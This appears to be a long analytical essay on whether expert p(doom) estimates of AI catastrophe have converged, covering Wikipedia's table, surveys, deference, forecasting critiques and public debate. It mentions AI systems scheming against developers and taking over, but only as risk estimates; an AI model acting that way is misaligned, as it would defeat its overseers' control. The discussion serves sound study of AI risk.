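Whether the estimates appear to have gathered depends largely on whose are included. In the week Jacob Coxon resigned, Axios cited Hinton, Musk and Amodei as agreeing with Evan Hubinger. Another Axios article published the same day added Yampolskiy and LeCun and described the estimates as "scattered".

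Readers then pass on the figures they remember. The software developer Armin Ronacher looked up p(doom) on Wikipedia after reading about Hubinger's post. Of the estimates there, *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026) mentions only Amodei's 10–25%, which Ronacher describes as the probability of "something bad happening", a much looser phrase than Amodei's own.

The estimates have gathered if they are close together now and were further apart before. Wikipedia's table and a February 2026 survey are evidence about the present. The only evidence about change in a fixed group is a short list that Scott Alexander published in March 2023.

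### Wikipedia's 39 rows

On 29 November 2026, 7 of the 39 rows in Wikipedia's table were wholly inside the band, and 10 were at 70% or more.

| Entry | Rows | People |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6 | Andreessen, Booch, Destiny, LeCun, 15, Casey Newton (journalist) |
| A range ending at 10% | 3 | MacAskill, Mann, Nate Silver (statistician) |
| Wholly inside 10–25% | 7 | Amodei, Bengio, Buterin, Fridman, Hinton, Khan, Ord |
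| A wider range that overlaps 10–25% | 7 | Aaronson, Karnofsky, Legg, Leike, Musk, Shear, Kevin Roose (journalist) |
| Only a minimum, of 10% or less | 3 | Altman, Hassabis, Hubinger |
| 50% | 3 | Christiano, Irving, Emad Mostaque (co-founder of Stability AI) |
| 70% or more | 10 | Critch, Duvenaud, Hendrycks, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Leahy, Mowshowitz, Tegmark, Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky |

Some entries are ranges or minimums, so the person's best guess is uncertain. Hubinger's could be 12% or 60%, and MacAskill's could be exactly 10%. At most 20 of the 39 people could have a best guess between 10% and 25%.

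The estimates in the table are widely spread, although their median, 20%, is between 10% and 25%. Only 10 of the 37 entries we could use are in that band, and the middle half of the entries runs from about 9% to about 72%. To calculate these figures, we replaced each range with its midpoint, treated minimums and maximums as exact, and left out Altman and Hassabis because "more than zero" isn't a usable number.

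The median also depends on which of Hinton's two figures in the table it includes. He gives 10–20% as his all-things-considered view and more than 50% as his independent impression. The calculation above uses the lower figure. Using 50% instead raises the median to 27.5%, just above the band.

The people inside the band also aren't all estimating the same thing. Ord's 10% is for an existential catastrophe by 2120, Hinton's 10–20% covers thirty years, and Hubinger's minimum of 10% covers ten. If the yearly risk is constant, which is a rough assumption, Ord's estimate is equivalent to about 1% over ten years and Hinton's to 3.5–7%, so Hubinger's minimum is about ten times Ord's estimate. The events differ too. Ord's includes disasters that people survive, so his figure for extinction alone would be even lower.

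### The list of March 2023

Alexander's list, in Astral Codex Ten, gave estimates for six named people besides himself. None of the six has a clear like-for-like pair.

| Person | March 2023 | Later figure | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | 2% | 5–50%, October 2026 | No, the later range covers more kinds of doom |
| Will MacAskill | 3% | 1–10%, 2025 | Unclear |
| Paul Christiano | 10–20% | 15%, September 2026 | No, the later figure is for loss of control within three years |
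| Eli Lifland | 35% | 35–40%, in a list copied in August 2025 | Unclear |
| Holden Karnofsky | 50% | Roughly 50%, July 2025 | Probably not |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 90% | Over 95%, undated | Unclear, and both are minimums |

Alexander himself warned that Karnofsky's 50% answered only "a somewhat related question".

The spread has not clearly narrowed. In 2023 the odds at Yudkowsky's 90% were 441 times those at Aaronson's 2%. MacAskill now probably has the lowest figure. The odds at Yudkowsky's 95% are 171 times MacAskill's if his best guess is 10%, and about 1,900 times if it is 1%. The ratio between the most and least worried person's odds could therefore have fallen by more than half or grown about fourfold.

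The six have not moved towards the band either. In 2023 only Christiano was inside it. The group's median was 25%, halfway between his 15% (the middle of his range) and Lifland's 35%, although nobody had given a figure between 20% and 35%. The later figures, again using midpoints, give a median of about 32%. Most of that rise comes from Aaronson's answer to a broader question. If we count him at 5%, the bottom of his range, the median is 26%.

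Christiano is still the only one of the six whose later figure is wholly inside the band, and even that depends on which of his figures is chosen. In autumn 2026 he also gave 4% for one year, which is below the band, and a coin flip if AI is built as fast as possible, which is above it. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that problems with misaligned AI stop people from going about their lives normally within a year at "maybe 20 percent". That event is broader than takeover because it includes collateral damage as well as death and enslavement.

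The 2023 list also left out most of the people with high estimates. Alexander noted that it wrongly made everyone except Yudkowsky seem to be at 50% or below. He couldn't think of other pessimists his readers would know who had published a number.

Of the ten estimates of 70% or more in Wikipedia's table, seven are dated, all between December 2023 and September 2025. Some of these people may have held the same view in 2023 without announcing it, but published estimates now cover the top of the scale better than they did then, which is the opposite of gathering in a low band.

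### One question for 59 people

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field, were asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine of them agreed to publish their answers. Because everyone was asked about the same event and deadline, the answers are easier to compare than the estimates in a public list.

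| Measure | Answer |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% |
| Lower quartile | 14% |
| Median | 25% |
| Mean | 34% |
| Upper quartile | 50% |
| Highest | 95% |

The median is at the top of the 10–25% band, but the answers varied widely. A quarter of the group gave 14% or less and a quarter gave 50% or more, and the odds at 50% are about six times the odds at 14%. Answers between 20% and 29% were the most common. A second, smaller cluster began at 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

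Some of that spread comes from how people read "disempowerment". One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another would not call a future disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even without humans as they exist today.

Buck Shlegeris is above the band on AI takeover and below it on extinction. In an online discussion of the survey, he put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together these give about a 9% chance of a takeover in the next decade that leads to extinction (0.35 × 0.25).

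The survey also asked when respondents expected an AI able to automate more than 90% of jobs. Those who expected it sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected timing account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates.

The 59 people were also more alike than the field as a whole. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared an outlook, given them memos by some of its most central figures, and then polled them. The organisers accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects for people with such views, but thought many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. If the critic was right, estimates among researchers in general are probably more spread out than this group's.

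Estimates varied far more in the 2022 forecasting tournament, which included many sceptics. The 5th and 95th percentiles for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were about one in a million and 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

Summit participants were asked the question only once, so their answers can't show a trend. The nearest earlier figure is in Alexander's 2023 list, where he put the average for people working on AI alignment at about 30%. The summit's mean was 34%. The groups and questions differ, but the comparison doesn't suggest that people in the field have moved down into the 10–25% range.

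An average can also fall inside the band when few individual estimates do. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years was 14.4%, but the median was 5%, so at least half of the researchers gave 5% or less. At the summit, the median was inside the band and the mean was above it. Reporting only the average inside the band could therefore make either survey appear to show agreement on 10–25%.

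### How a band can appear without agreement

Public figures borrow each other's estimates. Musk and Hinton, for example, have each said that they agree with the other on 10–20%, so counting these as separate opinions overstates how much independent agreement there is.

Rounding also makes estimates cluster. In Wikipedia's table, Buterin's 12% is the only figure between 5% and 95%, including the ends of ranges, that isn't a multiple of five. The figure 10% appears in 11 of the 39 rows, either as the estimate or as one end of a range. If people choose from a few round numbers, someone who thinks the risk is about 7% and someone who thinks it is about 14% may both say 10%.

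Seven people's estimates fall wholly within the band, but if it began at 11% instead of 10%, only those of Bengio, Buterin and Khan would.

Researchers who defer to one another can state similar probabilities even when their own reasoning leads to different ones. Suppose five researchers have independent estimates of 1%, 4%, 10%, 25% and 60%, which average 20%. If each moves halfway towards the average, they will state 10.5%, 12%, 15%, 22.5% and 40%, putting four of the five between 10% and 25%.

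| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent impression | 1% | 4% | 10% | 25% | 60% | 20% |
| All-things-considered view | 10.5% | 12% | 15% | 22.5% | 40% | 20% |

Two of the five had estimates between 10% and 25% before, and four do now. The average hasn't changed, and none of them has learned anything about AI except what the others think. If they read each other's new estimates and adjust the same way again, the range will narrow to about 15–30%, but the second adjustment only counts the same five opinions again.

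Liam Robins, Scott Alexander and Noah Smith all reached estimates between 10% and 25% partly by giving weight to other people's forecasts. Dan Hendrycks's estimate rose out of that range.

### The case for deferring

A researcher's all-things-considered view can honestly differ from their independent impression, because when people who have studied the same arguments reach very different answers, each has some reason to think their own answer is wrong.

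A researcher with no reason to think they are better informed than the others should also expect to score better by adopting the group's average forecast. Forecasters often score a probability by squaring its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. In the example above, the average forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if there is no catastrophe and 0.64 if there is one. The five independent impressions score an average of 0.087 and 0.687 respectively. The average forecast does better either way, and this holds for any group whose members disagree.

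The argument is weaker for someone who does have such a reason. It also doesn't settle whose opinions to average. Suppose someone's independent impression is 50% and they move halfway towards another group's median. They would end up at about 25% if they chose the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, whose median for extinction was about 0.4%, and at 37.5% if they chose the people at the summit, whose median was 25%. The two groups answered different questions, which someone who defers can easily overlook. Alexander and Hinton both deferred and arrived at roughly 20% or below, but they could have arrived elsewhere by trusting different people.

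Deferring to other people's estimates helps each researcher but makes the published figures less useful to everyone else, because anyone who wants to know what the arguments suggest needs independent impressions. Hinton's is the only row in Wikipedia's table that gives both an independent estimate and one adjusted towards other people's views. The summit's question didn't specify which kind to give, and Christiano called his September 2026 figures "all-things-considered" without saying whether he had made such an adjustment.

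## Whether the figures can be trusted at all

Deferring to other people's estimates makes sense only if those estimates contain some information about AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think they contain almost none. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not act on such numbers. They reissued the essay in October 2026, after Hubinger's post had put p(doom) in the news. They object to probabilities of extinction, but not in principle to probabilities for unique events, and Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts the effects of AI.

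### No past cases, no tested model and no usable record

They argue that a probability has no authority of its own. If the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. They see three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic: count similar events in the past, derive the number from a reliable theory, or point to a record of good forecasts.

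Counting past accidents works for car insurance, where choosing one set of accidents over another might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to estimate this way because it is less clear which past cases to count. Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no exact precedent, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

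Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids, even though nobody has recorded an impact that ended a civilisation. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is an attempt to estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need from comparisons with the brain. That might help to predict when such AI will arrive, but not whether people could control it.

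Forecasters must therefore rely on their own judgment, which varies widely. After months of debate in the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. One written argument was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it rests on any special knowledge.

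A good record in other subjects doesn't settle whom to trust either, since someone who is excellent at calling elections may know nothing about AI. Scoring rules are also very poor at catching people who exaggerate tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does too but never goes below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under the logarithmic rule, which penalises people for giving a low probability to what actually happens. Under the squared-distance rule, it would take about a trillion.

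The two forecasters differ on only 1% of questions, and then only slightly. Under the logarithmic rule, the gap between their average scores is roughly 0.0001 or less, while chance makes each score vary by about 0.3. The effect of chance on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting the gap takes an enormous number of them.

These totals apply only if the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both scores almost equally, and something like 100,000 forecasts would be enough, which is still far more than anyone has made. Larger exaggerations are easier to catch, and by the same scaling, roughly a thousand forecasts would expose someone who never went below 20%. But a record of forecasts about elections and wars would not reveal that someone exaggerates only the danger of AI.

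### Why they want governments to ignore the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a contested belief that reasonable people can reject. By that standard, a government that stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download would owe an explanation to everyone who lost the benefits of those models, and it could not justify the ban by citing a forecaster's 10% estimate of catastrophe.

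They also worry about officials multiplying the probability by the number of lives at stake. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which could seem to justify halting AI altogether. At 0.01%, the expected loss is 800,000, so the case for a drastic policy would depend on a hundredfold difference in probability that nobody can measure.

Officials may also misunderstand the number. Lina Khan called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, but Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower. They suspect that most published figures are too high, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) shows commitment to AI safety. They don't discuss why estimates might be too low, because they think people who want restrictions have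 to justify their estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how anyone could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. He also thought that a good policy should help if the risk turned out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer assumes that people should be free to build AI unless others can justify restricting it, but someone who sees AI development as a gamble with other people's lives would ask the developers to prove that it is safe.

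Another reader pointed out that choosing a policy requires an estimate of the difference it would make, which an overall p(doom) doesn't provide. People can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody does anything, then subtract the effect of diverting it. AI has no clear equivalent of doing nothing, because companies work on making their systems obedient in order to sell them. This is a good argument against using a single p(doom) in policy, but a weaker one against conditional estimates such as Ryan Greenblatt's, which compare the risk of takeover under different plans.

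### King and Huang on stating numbers in public

Isaac King thinks p(doom) is both ambiguous and bad for persuasion. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, which he labels complete speculation, he argues that most people find explicit probabilities strange, as they do the idea that AI might kill everyone, and that hearing both at once makes them reject both. People learned to worry about climate change and nuclear war without first having to accept a theory of probability. King would tell a general audience that companies are gambling with people's lives on an unproven technology, and would name the exact event to someone comfortable with probability. He also thinks a high p(doom) has become a sign of group membership, which makes it easy for opponents to dismiss everyone who uses the term.

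A commenter replied that if campaigners only call AI risky, opponents will say that every technology is risky and people are still alive. That is hard to answer without mentioning probabilities. King agreed that campaigners could use them at that point, since the other side would have raised the subject.

*Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang told the podcast host Ezra Klein that Hinton's 10% estimate was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific. Huang also called such predictions hurtful because they might scare young people away from college. *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Hinton calls his number a guess and means it as a warning, like telling people that a bus has a 10% chance of crashing.

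Two days before the podcast came out, Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, quoted Huang as saying there was a "0% chance" that AI would end the world by 2030. His figure covers only about four years, so it doesn't contradict Hinton's estimate for the coming decades. But it has no more research behind it than Hinton's does, and it implies a certainty that Hinton has never claimed.

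Huang also told Klein that the pessimists' track record was "literally horrible". That is a fair criticism of anyone who predicted a smaller disaster that did not happen by the date they gave. But the track record is weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction, so the record would contain only failures however high the risk had been.

### What a rough number is good for

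Vague words have the same weakness as numbers, but it is harder to notice. Hickman (2024), an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that they themselves use words such as "negligible" for the risk. An experiment with 23 NATO officers showed that people understand such words very differently.

Hickman's best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In the preceding weeks, a magazine article said that Russia probably wouldn't attack, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and another article said it would not happen. Over the same period, the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% on 15 December to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Readers could see from those numbers that the danger was growing and roughly how fast. But Metaculus has a long record of resolved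 questions, and no such record exists for extinction. The example shows that numbers are useful for communicating a change, but not that the numbers for AI are accurate.

Another reply is that decisions need some estimate of the risk, even a bad one. A government that divides its money between asteroids, climate change and AI is acting on a view of how dangerous each is, even if it never writes that view down. People who work on preventing an AI takeover need estimates too. One commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* constantly compares the risk if an AI system secretly schemes against its developers with the risk if it doesn't.

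Such decisions may not need a precise number. *Cutting AI Safety down to size*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe as more than enough reason to seek a pause, and says that differences above that level rarely affect what people should do. A sceptic from a study of disagreements about AI risk commented on Astral Codex Ten that even 0.1% to 1% was "frighteningly high". People whose estimates differ a hundredfold might therefore agree that the danger deserves attention, but they would probably disagree about a ban, the kind of decision Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

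Hickman also thinks that revisions show what evidence a person considers important. She imagines someone who puts the risk at one in a million and raises it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. Someone else, who started at 10%, moves only to 10.2%. The sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance and the worrier 80%, so the attack surprised only the sceptic.

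The sceptic's numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the estimate to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's starting figure of one in a million. Readers can find this mistake because Hickman wrote the numbers down, but they couldn't have shown anything was wrong if the sceptic had gone from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely".

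### One figure and a change in that figure

The objection that nobody has a basis for an estimate applies fully to a single figure, but only partly to a change. Whether someone's 10% should be 0.1% depends on a starting point that nobody can check. A change depends on how strongly the new evidence points towards catastrophe, and people can agree about that even when their estimates are far apart. Suppose a report on faster AI research is twice as likely to appear in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. It should raise an estimate of 0.1% to 0.2%, and an estimate of 20% to 33%.

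| Objection | Effect on a single figure | Effect on a change in one person's figure |
|---|---|---|
| No comparable past events | Leaves the starting point without a basis | Smaller, because only the strength of the new evidence matters |
| "Doom" has many meanings | Hides what the figure is about, unless the speaker defines it | None in a like-for-like pair, but can otherwise create a change that never happened |
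| Worried people choose this work | Makes the average figure too high | None if a person's bias stays the same |
| Answers vary from day to day | Small compared with the differences between people | Can be larger than the change itself |
| Nobody can score a forecast of extinction | Leaves errors undetected | The same, though events can test the nearer forecasts behind the change |

The strength of new evidence is still a judgment, and nobody can verify that the report is twice as likely in one world as in the other. But readers can examine a stated reason. When Gary Marcus raised his figure to 3% because of Musk's conduct, they could check what Musk had done and decide whether it justified roughly tripling the odds. They can't do this for Carlsmith's revision to more than 10%, which came without a reason.

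Narayanan and Kapoor expect few genuine revisions, because they think hardly any evidence bears on the question and people therefore tend to keep the opinions they started with. The organisers of the 2022 tournament did report that few participants changed their minds. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an estimate that hasn't changed for years isn't evidence that its holder has tested it.

### How the audience and the wording change the answer

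In 2021 Rob Bensinger asked researchers how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what people intended. The median of 44 answers was 30%. A survey of a similar group had a median of only 10%, although its question was broader and covered every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including misuse.

The answer format may explain part of the gap between the surveys' medians. The survey with the lower median gave people a list of probabilities that began at 0.0001%, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger thought this made low answers seem normal. His own survey had a larger share of respondents from his institute, MIRI, whose staff are unusually pessimistic. But its median was still 26% without MIRI staff and everyone who gave no affiliation.

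One participant in the discussion of the results said they had felt uneasy about giving their real probabilities in a 2020 survey, for fear of making the community look weird. They gave them anyway, but it felt odd to write 65% where they expected respected colleagues to write 10%. After two conversations with people who might be put off by high numbers, they noticed that they had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities of powerful AI arriving within ten years.

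Bensinger's proposed reason for this was that someone who calls a danger improbable but worth worrying about sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it probable sounds like a crank. If that were the main influence, anonymous surveys should produce higher figures than public statements do. Michael Aird, who compiled the database of estimates, pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced lower figures than Bensinger's. At least one person feels this pressure, but nobody knows how much it affects the published figures.

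Wording can matter far more with people who have thought less about the question. The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. Researchers who have thought about AI for years probably have steadier views, but the result is a reason to distrust any comparison between surveys that worded the question differently.

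### Who gains from a high or a low number

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, has suggested that people who describe extreme dangers may have political goals or want attention, and that companies asking for new AI laws may hope to escape their duties under existing ones, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*. Hinton replied in an interview with NDTV Profit that people like Huang have a large financial interest in not slowing AI down.

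Shendruk, who calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", thinks talk of extinction also benefits AI companies by drawing attention away from the harm AI already does. She cites a database of more than 1,600 incidents, including a self-driving car that struck a child and a scam that used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take almost $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Campaigners also have an incentive to give high numbers, which make a pause seem urgent, though the fear of sounding like a crank discourages them.

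Harford adds that people often make forecasts for reasons other than accuracy. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, tried to apply Newton's physics to the economy. He had little success with this method but did well by advertising the predictions that came true.

An incentive can explain why someone gives a number, but it can't show that the number is wrong. We also can't assume that opposing incentives cancel out, since nobody knows how strong each one is. Incentives matter most when someone's estimate and situation change at the same time. Someone who raises an estimate while launching a campaign, or lowers it after joining an AI company, may have learned something or may have a new incentive to give that figure.

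### Forecasts with dates and smaller disasters

Forecasts about smaller AI disasters avoid some of these problems, because people can check them. The AI forecasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which Harford describes, predict financial losses of a billion pounds or more, as well as deaths. Their forecast for a catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, is 8.5% by 2050, and AI accounts for only part of that.

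The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%. Yet the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had thought extinction by AI much less likely than the experts did, so expecting more small disasters evidently doesn't have to mean expecting extinction.

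The 2022 tournament has now produced some scores. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and experts did equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they had given these probabilities to the scores that AI systems went on to achieve:

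| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' views on how fast AI will improve. It is a weaker reason to discount their low estimates of extinction, which depended mainly on their belief that people would cope with advanced AI.

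Forecasters also can't extrapolate from small disasters to extinction, as scientists do with asteroids, where small and large ones obey the same physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that counting deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the count would cover only today's systems, and the worry is about systems that don't exist yet. Harford gives a related warning about a computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask whether customers would buy it in mainframes, which the company sold, or in laptops and game consoles.

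A smaller disaster could still change an estimate of extinction risk. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. They think an AI disaster that kills a thousand people by 2035 is 90% likely if the world is headed for catastrophe and 30% likely if it isn't. If the disaster happens, their odds triple and their estimate rises to 25%. If it doesn't, their estimate falls to about 1.6%. Noah Smith would in some cases lower his estimate after a small disaster, because he thinks it can warn society in time to prevent a large one. Counting disasters can't settle that disagreement, but seeing what governments did after each one would help.

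Forecasters have looked for near-term questions whose answers would bring worried and sceptical forecasters closer together. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers might change people's estimates. A separate study asked worried and sceptical forecasters to search for such questions together. Their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart, and one of the best questions they found, with an answer due by 2030, could be expected to narrow that gap by about one point.
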